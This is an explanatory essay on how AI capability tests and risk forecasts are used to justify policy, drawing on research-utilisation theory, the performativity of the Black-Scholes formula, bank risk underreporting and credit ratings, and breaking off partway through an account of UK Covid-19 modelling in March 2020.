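# How AI risk forecasts and capability evaluations can come to justify policy

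## What does it mean for a forecast or a test to justify a policy?

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, announced that three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, drew a policy conclusion in the same press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, saying that the weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

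Governments and AI companies often cite tests of what AI models can do, and forecasts of what later models will do, when they restrict AI, permit it or try to speed it up. They rely heavily on this evidence because many of the harms under discussion have not happened and so cannot be counted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as policy evidence alongside observed harm.

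When a minister cites a number, the citation alone does not show whether the minister changed policy because of it or chose the policy first and then looked for support.

### Forecasts, tests and thresholds

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or when it will happen. A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, with no claim about how likely those assumptions are. Readers easily confuse the two because a detailed scenario reads much like a prediction. Bengio and colleagues use both, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies and runs forecasting exercises.

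A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. Testers can rarely try the harmful act itself, so they measure performance on proxy tasks, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as tasks meant to give strong evidence about the capability of concern. Some proxies are much closer to the real act than others. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on the work of the think tank RAND, Wei (2025) ranks the methods from lowest to highest: multiple-choice questions, questions with free answers, long tasks that a model must carry through many steps, and uplift studies. Uplift studies, usually randomised trials, measure how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. Each step up the ranking adds realism but needs more money, time and expertise, which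 is one reason policymakers will see many more results from the lowest-ranked methods than from the highest.

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a rule or company policy calls for a set response. The public's concern is risk, which depends only partly on capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends using capability as an imperfect proxy for risk because it is easier to evaluate. Under such a threshold, development or release may go ahead if the model falls below the line, or if it is above the line and the developer has adequate safeguards in place. The line is hard to define. The DeepMind paper gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases their ability to cause severe harm, and points out that somebody has to decide what counts as "meaningfully" and which weapons are in scope.

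A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards or limits on release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

Academics, government bodies, companies and campaigning organisations all produce evaluations, and the results reach officials through briefings, expert syntheses like the international report, and formal consultations. Wei warns that a policymaker being briefed may have a minute for a one-page summary. For formal consultations, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. For a given comment length, businesses introduced less evidence than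 other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study does not show what the agencies did with this evidence.

### What research is for

Scholars of policymaking have studied that second matter since the 1970s. They commonly sort the uses of research into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic, a scheme that owes much to the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss. Her paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) listed seven meanings, which the scheme condenses into three.

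In the textbook case, called instrumental use, officials have a problem, research supplies the missing information, and they act on it. Weiss thought this was rare. She said it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and findings that are clear, well supported and understood, arrive on time and do not conflict with strong political interests. Studies that met these conditions usually affected narrow, low-level decisions. A safety framework looks like an attempt to create these conditions, since it specifies in advance the decision, who will make it and what information they will use. However, it cannot ensure that the findings will be clear or that opposing political interests will be weak.

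Conceptual use is slower. Ideas from research gradually change how officials and the informed public think about an issue, and no single study decides anything. Weiss called this enlightenment and believed most social research had its influence this way. She had some reservations about it, because nothing in the process filters out mistakes, and a sensational finding can spread further than a sound one. AI forecasts could easily influence policy this way. An official who has heard a predicted date for very powerful AI several times may plan around it without having read the method behind it.

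Symbolic use covers Weiss's political and tactical models. In the political model, people who have already taken a position because of their interests or ideology use research to argue for it. In the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters, because an agency points out that it is doing research to deflect criticism or gain prestige. Weiss was fairly tolerant of political use, observing that research has a better chance of affecting the outcome when some people are already on its side.

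The political scientist Christina Boswell thought that most of this literature, including Weiss's work, still treated influence on policy as the main reason anyone values research. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), she asks why governments keep commissioning research that they then ignore. Electoral pressure, overworked officials and badly written studies can each explain why governments ignore research, but not why they keep commissioning it. She argues that research has two further functions. Its legitimising function is to make an organisation look competent, and so to strengthen the organisation's claim to money or jurisdiction. Its substantiating function is to lend authority to a particular policy position against its rivals. The term legitimising use, taken broadly, covers both functions. It means citing research to lend authority to a decision or body, whether or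 not the research affected the decision.

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, expects organisations to use research for legitimacy when their position is insecure and others judge them more by what they say and decide than by visible results. She expects substantiating use where a policy is contested and the contestants accept that technical evidence should settle the matter. She illustrated the theory with the European Commission's work on immigration, which she chose because it was likely to fit, so the case shows that such use occurs but not how often.

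AI policy meets her conditions fairly well. The disputes are sharp, the knowledge is uncertain, and most parties say they want technical answers. The testing bodies are also new, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its mission. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations take on the authority of formal technical standards without the consensus process that gives standards that authority. They add that people can choose among evaluations strategically because there is little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose.

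Critics use "policy-based evidence", an inversion of "evidence-based policy", to describe research that somebody commissions or selects to support a policy they have already chosen. A British parliamentary committee took up the phrase in 2006, when it told ministers not to commission research to justify an agreed policy. According to the government's reply in the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *First Special Report*, the committee accepted that ministers also weigh other factors, including political expediency, but asked them to be open about doing so. That emphasis on openness seems right. A government may reasonably restrict a technology on grounds of value or caution, but it misleads people when it presents that choice as the result of a measurement.

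### Informing, justifying and altering

A number informs a choice if a different number could have led to a different choice. Test results appear to have informed several developers' choices in this way in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, these developers released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the tests had ruled this out, the developers would no longer have had their stated reason for the extra safeguards.

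If a policymaker would have made the same choice without a number, the number serves only to justify a choice already made. US rulemaking may be a large-scale example. Tran and colleagues cite work by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love explains that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. But the law requires agencies to consider comments, and an agency that weighs an argument and rejects it has used it honestly. We can't tell from the unchanged text whether an agency did this or never had an open mind.

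A model or forecast can also change what it describes, an effect called performativity. The standard example is an option-pricing formula that traders adopted and that market prices then came to resemble. In the opposite case, counterperformativity, using a model makes the world fit it less well. For example, a forecast of an AI-assisted attack might frighten a government into tightening security. If the attack never comes, the forecast looks wrong, though it may have helped prevent the attack. A forecast of rapid progress, on the other hand, might look right partly because it drew in investment that sped progress up.

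These describe the effects a number has, and one number can have all of them. A ministry might commission a forecast to defend a decision it has already made. A second ministry, with no position, might read the same forecast and change its plans, and investors might change the outcome by acting on it.

None of this requires fraud or even an error. An agency might run ten sound tests of a foreign model, of which six show it to be worse than a domestic rival and four show it to be better or equal. If the agency publishes only the six, every figure is true but readers get a false picture. If it publishes all ten, a minister might still conclude that the model is dangerous because it is worse. A model can be worse at mathematics and still be safe, so that conclusion needs separate evidence, for instance about security, or an argument about dependence on foreign suppliers that no benchmark could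 provide. Performativity can also occur when everyone has acted in good faith.

### Telling the cases apart

Since the number itself will not give the answer, one has to look at what surrounds it.

Nobody can directly observe whether a single result would have been published and used had it pointed the other way. The best substitute is to list everything the same body commissioned, with dates, and compare the list with what it released and what officials quoted. If an agency has published findings its minister disliked, there is some reason to trust its next one. A promise to publish, made before testing starts, is also some evidence. Boswell's article adds that publicity is a clue to why an organisation uses research. An organisation that wants research to guide its own work has no special interest in being seen to use it, one that seeks legitimacy publicises its use widely, and one defending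 a position publicises selectively. The clue is weaker for AI, because a developer whose framework commits it to publish its results will publicise them whatever its reasons.

Draft rules, minutes, budgets, contracts and speeches, set in order of date, can show whether a policy was decided before the forecast or test result came in. The British government's reply quotes a 2003 review of policy pilots, which held that if a policy is "already cast in stone" then a pilot is redundant and should not take place. A decision rule fixed in advance can look the same on a timeline as a decision taken in advance, but the rule still lets the result determine the response. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers agree on a capability threshold while they design the test and do not debate it during the evaluation. Its worked example sets the threshold at a model that, in 10% of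 attempts, writes code able to spread through a network and do damage. Scores of 4% and 14% then lead to different responses, whereas either score can support either response if the threshold is debated only after the score is known.

Developers sometimes have a fair reason not to set a threshold in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's policy on capabilities that may need stronger safeguards but for which the company has not yet set thresholds. According to the policy, by the time a model has such a capability, evidence may show that the safeguards are unnecessary. But waiting also means that the company will choose the rule for those capabilities after seeing some of the results.

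Mandates, terms of reference and funding agreements usually show who chose the question that a forecast or test addresses. In the DeepSeek case, the White House's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, which determined whose models would be examined but not what the tests would find. Wei advises evaluators to pick capabilities that would get policymakers' attention and prompt them to act, even if these are not the most concerning ones in isolation. This is reasonable advice, because a test that nobody can act on is largely wasted, but it means that the published tests are not a fair sample of what models can and cannot do. Officials may influence the choice of question because they intend to use the research or because they want support for a position, and Boswell's indicators help to distinguish these motives. Officials who intend to use the research follow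 it closely and take up its findings, while those seeking support are interested in the topic and the headline but not much in the method.

All of these tests concern how a forecast or evaluation is used. Its accuracy is a separate question, which motive alone can't settle. NIST says the US testing body's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That is a reason to check the body's comparisons carefully, but it isn't evidence that any of them is wrong. With developers, it can be hard even to tell which result they would prefer, since, as Abdu and Jacobs point out, the same evaluations serve as marketing, as tools of governance and as evidence for or against regulation. A high score advertises a powerful product, but it may also prompt regulation. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate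 that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, Abdu and Jacobs read his testimony as a case for delaying regulation, and they may be right. But Bengio and colleagues, who had no product to protect, later reported serious gaps in testing as well, and found that reliable testing before release had become harder.

The most direct evidence on whether a sponsor's motives affect the quality of a test comes from outside AI. Vaganay (2014), in *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?*, used data on more than 230 pilot evaluations that four British government departments commissioned between 1997 and 2010 to test whether evaluations were less credible when the government had already committed to the reform. Pilots were significantly shorter when the government had committed. Commitment had no significant effect on which sites the departments selected, and Vaganay found no effect on how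 fully the reports gave the outcomes, though only six reports were read closely for that last finding. If AI testing is similar, a sponsor's preference is more likely to affect how long testers have and what they are told to look for than to lead to a doctored result.

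## What do financial models show about models that shape their subject?

The option-pricing formula that traders adopted in the 1970s is the best-documented case of a model changing what it describes. Markets record prices every day, so researchers can compare the formula with market prices before and after traders began to use it. Most of the history comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) follows the early years of the Chicago exchange where the formula came into wide use, and *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) draws on more than sixty interviews with finance theorists and traders.

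### What an option is worth

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price (the strike price) up to a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a share trades at 100 and a call lets its holder buy at 100 in three months. If the share ends at 110, the call is worth 10. If it ends at 90, the call is worthless and the holder has lost only what they paid for it. Because the holder's possible loss is limited and the possible gain is not, the call is worth more when the share price swings more. Volatility, given as a percentage per year, is the usual measure of those swings.

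Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their pricing formula in 1973, and Robert C. Merton gave it the derivation most people now use. Someone who sells a call can offset the risk by holding the right number of shares and adjusting that number as the price moves. A perfectly offset position carries no risk, so it should earn no more than a safe loan would, and this pins down the price of the call. Nobody needs to guess whether the share will rise or fall. With an interest rate of zero the formula is

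C = S·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂), where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K is the strike price, T is the time left in years, σ is the volatility, and N(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. In the example, S and K are both 100, T is 0.25 and σ is 0.20. This makes σ√T 0.1, d₁ 0.05 and d₂ −0.05, so the call price is 100 × (0.520 − 0.480), or about 4. N(d₁) also gives the hedge, which is 0.52 of a share held for each call sold.

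Volatility is the only input that a trader can't look up. Traders therefore began to take an option's market price and solve the formula for the volatility that would produce it, which they named implied volatility. If the call in the example sells for 5, its implied volatility is about 25%. This let traders compare hundreds of different options on one scale. It also gave economists a way to test the formula. Volatility is a property of the share, not the option, so if the formula holds, all options on one share with the same expiry date have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price is a flat line.

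### From suspected gambling to an exchange

People had long regarded options as bets. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) records that Britain banned them in 1734 and again in 1834, France in 1806 and Illinois in 1874, though traders in Britain and France widely ignored the bans. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) reports that New York's stock exchange banned option dealing in 1885, with a $25 penalty, and the dealers moved to the smoking room next to the trading floor.

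The Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange, met the same suspicion in the late 1960s when it wanted to open a market in share options. One regulator compared options to "marijuana and thalidomide", as MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford recount in an essay for New Left Review. The Board hired the consultancy Nathan Associates, which hired prominent academic economists. Their 1969 report argued that investors are likely to be better off when they have more strategies to choose from. In Boswell's terms this was substantiating use, since the Board already wanted the options market and paid for research that would support it, though the economists may have believed what they wrote.

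Black and Scholes had not finished their work by then, and the report did not draw on it. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, and the formula later helped the exchange's reputation. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes made the issue of gambling go away, because traders' activity now counted as "efficient pricing". Rissman was an interested party, but his recollection fits how economists were coming to regard the formula in those years.

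Traders were less impressed at first. Mathew Gladstein, who had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices, found on the first day that market prices were 30 to 40 per cent higher. He phoned Scholes and called the model "a joke". Scholes and Merton checked it and stood by it. Gladstein then concluded that the options were overpriced and that he could make a great deal of money selling them.

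Black started a business selling printed sheets of theoretical option prices, which traders could carry on the floor. The sheets came with instructions for finding two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. If one option's implied volatility was 20% and the other's was 25%, a trader would buy the first and sell the second, and enough of these trades would bring the two figures closer together.

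Black and Scholes had found only a rough fit between their formula and prices in the old New York dealers' market, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that the fit in Chicago was at first even worse. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences had become too small to matter economically. The most thorough tests, which the economist Mark Rubinstein ran on Chicago transactions from 1976 to 1978, looked for departures from the flat line. Traders with Black's sheets were looking for the same departures and trading them away, so the formula may have passed its main test partly because its users had removed the evidence against it.

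Some of the formula's assumptions also came true. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing, that investors can borrow freely at the safe interest rate, and that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty. None of these assumptions was close to true in 1973. American rules limited how much anyone could borrow to buy shares, but regulators eventually exempted option dealers who kept their holdings near the hedge that the formula prescribed, so the formula helped make one of its own assumptions true. Trading costs also fell, but more because of technology and deregulation than because of the formula.

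### The crash of 1987

In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that an investor could get the protection of a put option without buying one, by using the option-pricing formula to make trades that copied its payoff. During the 1980s Leland's firm and its competitors sold this service to large funds as "portfolio insurance".

The copy requires the investor to sell as the market falls. Suppose a fund holds 100 shares at 100 each and wants to put a floor under their value for three months, again with volatility at 20%. Under the formula, it starts by selling 48 shares' worth. If the price drops at once to 90, the figure rises to 84, so the fund must sell another 36. One small fund's selling does not move the price. If many large funds sell together, they drive the price down further, and they must all sell again.

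On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever, and the futures contract that portfolio insurers mostly used fell 29%. The formula behind portfolio insurance assumes that share prices move in many small independent steps and that very large moves are extremely rare. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein later calculated that, on this assumption, the fall in the futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Leland's trader warned that day that making all the sales the method required would drive prices to zero.

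The flat line disappeared after the crash and has not come back. Implied volatility now varies with the strike price, in a pattern traders call the skew. MacKenzie cites work showing that the skew is too large for the actual behaviour of share prices to explain fully. If the insurers' selling deepened the crash, then a practice built on the formula helped make it less accurate. MacKenzie thinks nobody can now determine how much the selling deepened the crash.

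### Did the formula make itself true?

MacKenzie grades claims of this kind by strength. Generic performativity means only that people outside universities use a piece of economics. Effective performativity means that their use of it affects what happens. In "Barnesian" performativity, which he names after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a model makes the economy more like the model, and in counterperformativity it makes the economy less like the model.

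Traders' use of a theory does not prove that using it changed the market, just as a minister's citing a number does not prove that the number changed the policy. MacKenzie also points out that a model built into procedures or equipment can have effects even when the people using them doubt the model or have never heard of it. A capability threshold that a company has written into its release process could work in the same way.

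He argues that Black-Scholes reached the Barnesian grade, but only in the years before the crash. The main rival explanation is the exchange itself, which opened the same year the formula appeared. Before then, trade was scattered, and the public could buy options from dealers but hardly ever sell them. The exchange replaced this with a single market where professionals competed to buy and sell.

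Mixon tried to separate the two by comparing dealers' quotations for options on 17 shares, mostly in railways, from 1873 to 1875 with options on 20 heavily traded shares from 2001 to 2004. Seven regularities that economists know from modern markets appeared in both periods. For example, implied volatility tends to exceed the share's actual volatility, rises when the share price falls, and moves up and down together across different shares. None of these would occur if volatility were constant, as the formula assumes. Traders were therefore pricing options in a recognisably modern way a hundred years before they had the mathematics. Some also hedged. In 1902 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that London dealers who sold a call at once bought half the shares it covered, very near the 0.52 in the example above.

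The level of prices did change. In the 1870s implied volatility averaged 49.7% against actual volatility of 24.7%, while in the modern sample the figures were 43.1% and 37.8%. To date the change, Mixon followed one company, McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990. The gap averaged 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards, with little sign of a decline before the opening. He credits the exchange with most of the fall, but also concludes that Barnesian performativity occurred, since prices moved towards the formula. I think his dates favour the exchange more than that conclusion allows. However, the evidence covers only one share, and the earlier prices were those dealers advertised to the public, which probably included a generous margin.

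The sociologist Healy, in a commentary on MacKenzie's book, worries that MacKenzie sets too low a standard for saying that people "perform" a theory. Markets consist of people acting on ideas, so in a weak sense people perform every economic theory they use, and much of what MacKenzie describes in Chicago is lobbying and institution-building that sociologists already understood under those names. Healy accepts that the traders' hunt for unequal implied volatilities is a real feedback loop, but he asks why it held. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic error and published a formula that gave double the right price, traders who relied on it would have lost money and dropped it. MacKenzie uses the same example to argue that authority alone could not have made just any formula come true. So the formula must have been roughly right to begin with, and the loop could only bring prices closer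 to it.

Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, goes further and argues that the model never fulfilled itself, because the 1987 crash proves that the financial world never fitted the underlying theory. The disagreement is about what has to come true for a model to fulfil itself. Option prices matched the formula's output for about a decade, but the assumption about how share prices move never became truer, as MacKenzie concedes. A fair reading is that traders' use of the formula helped to flatten implied volatilities for some years, that the exchange did more to lower the general level of prices, and that neither made large crashes rarer.

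### Forecasts that have to allow for their own effect

Other scholars had posed the general problem well before 1973. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether a published prediction can be correct if the people it describes read it and react. Simon considered election polls that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and after people respond, its probability is f(p). The forecast is correct only if p = f(p), in which case it is called self-consistent. For example, suppose an attack has a probability of 0.8 if nobody expects it, and people take more precautions the likelier they think it is, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, people's precautions lower the probability to 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. If the forecaster publishes 0.32 instead, people take fewer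 precautions and the probability is about 0.61. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

The 1954 papers showed that a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. In this simple case, f(p), the true probability once p is published, can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1. If f has no jumps, f(p) must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 1. The argument can fail if f has a jump. Suppose a government does nothing until the published probability reaches 0.5 and then acts forcefully, so that the true probability is 0.7 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. No published forecast can be accurate because the policy has a sharp trigger, as many rules do.

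When belief makes an event more likely, more than one forecast can be self-consistent. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the event's actual probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 then produce exactly the probability they announce. A forecaster who announces 0.9 produces a probability of 0.97, and one who announces 0.1 produces 0.03. Either would look like a good forecaster afterwards, although their forecasts contradict each other and neither had to know anything about the subject. A technology that succeeds only if investors expect it to might behave roughly like this.

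In the attack example, forecasters may also have reasons to misstate the risk. An accurate forecast leaves the probability of an attack at 0.5. Falsely announcing that an attack is certain would cut it to 0.2, so a forecaster who cares mostly about preventing attacks has a reason to exaggerate. If the warning worked, that forecaster would lose points under a scoring rule. Announcing that there is no risk would raise the probability to 0.8, but a forecaster who cares mostly about the cost of precautions still has a reason to do it. Readers who suspect either motive will start to discount the forecasts, which changes f.

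The New Left Review essay gives an example of an honest way to plan for the worst. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between buyer and seller in every option traded on an American exchange, and its failure would bring down the whole market. Around 2000, MacKenzie found that it was using models in which extreme price moves are far more common than under a bell curve. The corporation's aim was to make a world with such frequent extremes less likely, so the models served more as scenarios than as forecasts.

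Computer scientists have applied the same mathematics to systems that learn from data. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, considers predictions that alter the population they describe. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining on fresh data leads to a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. In the attack example, a forecaster who keeps republishing the latest probability similarly goes from 0.8 to 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54, and closes in on 0.5. The paper calls a model optimal if it has the lowest error once its own influence on the data is counted. A stable model may not be optimal, partly because a modeller can reduce error by making people easier to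 predict.

### Models run by those they constrain

The traders of the 1970s had no reason to want a high or low volatility figure for its own sake, and a wrong one cost them money. Bank regulation, by contrast, can give banks a reason to want low risk estimates. A bank's equity, roughly its shareholders' money, absorbs losses before depositors and taxpayers do, so regulators require more of it when the bank takes more risk. The international Basel rules allow large banks to measure that risk with their own models. Bank managers usually prefer to hold less equity, because investors judge them by profit divided by equity.

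A bank reports a daily trading loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors multiply that figure to set the bank's required capital, and they raise the multiplier once losses have exceeded the figure five times in a year. A bank that reports honestly should exceed it two or three times a year, whatever the state of its finances. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and during stress across the financial system. Turbulent markets could also explain this pattern without any deliberate underreporting, because they reduce equity and make models that rely on calmer data underestimate losses. To address this, the paper used a step in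 the Basel rules at which the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly while the markets stay the same, and it found further signs that the motive was to reduce required capital.

German banks provide an even better comparison for ordinary lending because they moved to model-based rules in stages. At any one time, some loans came under a bank's own default estimates and others under the older fixed requirements. In the 2016 version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that banks' regulatory estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans under the model-based approach defaulted more often than the others, even though they carried lower capital requirements. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which honest error in the models would not explain. This suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and left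 it out of the estimates they gave the regulator.

Credit ratings went wrong in two ways, one of which was that banks designed products to fit the rating agencies' models. The agencies grade debts from AAA downwards, and many investors are allowed to hold only the higher grades. Before the crisis of 2007–08, banks packaged loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into slices so that the safest slice bore losses last. The agencies published the models they used to grade CDOs as software that banks could download. In their New Left Review essay, MacKenzie and Bamford describe how banks changed the mix of debts and reran the software until they found the highest-yielding package that would still get the grade they wanted. Two people whom MacKenzie interviewed had helped to build systems that automated this search. Because higher yield generally means higher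 risk, the banks were in effect looking for the riskiest package that would get the grade.

Default rates on subprime mortgage securities were about a hundred times higher than the rating agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in its 2006 model. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the assumptions defensible on the evidence of the time, but argue that banks made them false by building securities to exploit them. That probably explains some of the error, but house prices also fell, and the size of the error does not show how much each cause contributed.

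The other route was to adjust the model's result. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA slice that a leading agency's own model supported with the slice the agency approved for 916 CDOs. The agency often approved a larger one. It made the biggest adjustments where the model supported the smallest AAA slices, and the CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, so the analysts' judgement does not seem to have added information the model lacked. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for the next grade down.

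In the bank and rating studies, the results themselves shifted. That is a harsher finding than Vaganay's on British policy pilots, where the sponsor's commitment showed mainly in shorter trials. The difference may be that banks gained money directly from each favourable number, and that the models left many defensible choices to people who had a preference among them.

### How far this carries over to AI

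An option's price is whatever traders will pay, so it changes as soon as their beliefs do. But a published test report does not directly change what a trained AI model can do, such as write working attack code. In the notation above, f is a flat line for capability, so the problem of the self-defeating forecast does not arise.

People do act on reports. A worrying result may lead the developer to add safeguards or a government to restrict access, and it may change how companies train the next model. These responses take time, and they mostly change the risk from the tested model or the abilities of later ones. A test result can therefore stay correct about what a model can do while becoming a worse guide to the harm the model is likely to cause.

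Forecasts of AI progress are closer to the financial case, because investors can act on them. Nobody has measured this effect the way Rubinstein and Mixon measured option prices, and it would be easy to exaggerate. Such forecasts also lack the quick trading losses that kept the option formula roughly accurate. A trader with a bad formula loses money within days, whereas someone who forecasts an event ten years away can be wrong for most of a decade without penalty. MacKenzie thought an arbitrary formula could not have lasted, but his reason is therefore much weaker for AI forecasts, whether they are too alarming or too comforting.

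The evidence on banks and ratings applies even without a feedback loop, as long as the party facing the restriction also runs the measurement or can practice against it beforehand. AI developers who test their own models are often in that position, but it would take evidence about developers to show whether their results are biased in the same direction. Checking will be harder than it was with banks, because a supervisor could count the days on which a bank lost more than it had said it would, and there is no daily record of catastrophes to compare with an AI developer's test.

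## Did pandemic models drive policy or supply reasons for it?

Epidemics leave a daily record of deaths, which anyone can compare with a modeller's figures. But the record covers only the policy that a government followed, and many of the figures describe policies that it rejected. Britain's response to Covid-19 is a good case for studying this problem because ministers said they were following the science, the government later published much of the advice it had received, and a public inquiry has taken evidence from the modellers.

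### How a model arrives at a number of deaths

*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest epidemic models, which divide a population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed (recovered or dead). The modeller sets the rates at which people move from one group to the next. A key number is R, the reproduction number, which is the average number of people an infectious person infects. R₀ is its value at the start, when everyone is susceptible.

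Suppose R₀ is 2.4 and nobody changes their behaviour. Cases rise until 1 − 1/R₀ of the population, or 58%, have caught the disease. After that each infectious person infects fewer than one other, and the epidemic shrinks, though it goes on infecting people. The share who catch it in the end, z, is the solution of

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z),

which is about 88%. To get deaths, the modeller multiplies z by the population and by the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. In late February 2020 the British government's modellers had a "reasonable worst case" of this kind. As Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues (2022), in *Domesticating models*, report, it had 80% of Britons catching the virus and 1% of those dying, which came to about 520,000 deaths.

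The model represents a policy as an assumed cut in contacts between people. If measures halve contacts and stay in place, R starts at 1.2 and about 31% of people catch the disease, compared with 88% without measures. If they cut contacts by 60%, R starts at 0.96 and the outbreak dies out. Projected deaths therefore depend heavily on how well people comply, which nobody can measure in advance.

Report 9, which Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020, used a more detailed model called CovidSim. It simulates individuals who meet at home, school, work and in the wider community, and determines at random who infects whom. The team could estimate only some of its many parameters from data. According to van Basshuysen and colleagues, a later analysis found that three parameters mattered most: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before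 cases isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

The report's projections were conditional scenarios, not forecasts. It projected that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if neither the government nor the public did anything. If the government tried only to lessen the epidemic, by isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart, about 250,000 would die and patients would need far more critical care beds than hospitals had. Stricter measures to suppress the epidemic could keep demand within capacity, but might have to last until there was a vaccine. The team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That conclusion rests partly on a judgment about which harms are acceptable, which cannot come from an epidemic model.

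Cooper, Dimitriou and Arandjelovíc (2021), in *How Good is the Science That Informs Government Policy?*, object that the team took its R₀ of 2.4 from the first 425 cases in Wuhan, where people live and mix differently, and tried only values from 2.0 to 2.6. The narrow range probably had little effect on the headline figure, since raising R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 in the simple model above raises the share infected only from 80% to 90%. Their stronger objection is that the people most prone to infection catch a virus first, so an R estimated from early cases overstates how far the virus will spread among everyone else.

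Officials seem to have understated how fast the epidemic was growing. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said on 16 March that cases could double every five or six days. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis that found a doubling time of three days in Britain that month. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time at 3.7 to 4.2 days and said that Report 9 had explored a range that included this.

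### The change of course in March 2020

Engelmann and colleagues studied how newspapers and officials talked about modelling between January and March 2020. They analysed 111 articles from eight newspapers, along with papers from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, and from its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O.

Until the end of February, newspapers treated modelling as speculation about a distant disease. *The Times* reported on 15 February that hundreds of thousands of British people could die in the worst case, but neither it nor other newspapers showed much alarm.

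In the first twelve days of March, modelling supplied reasons to wait. The modellers assumed it was best to let the epidemic pass in a single wave, because suppressing it would only lead to a second wave once the measures ended. They therefore worked on when to introduce measures. On 12 March the government asked only people with symptoms to isolate, warned against acting too early, and said its decisions were "based on careful modelling".

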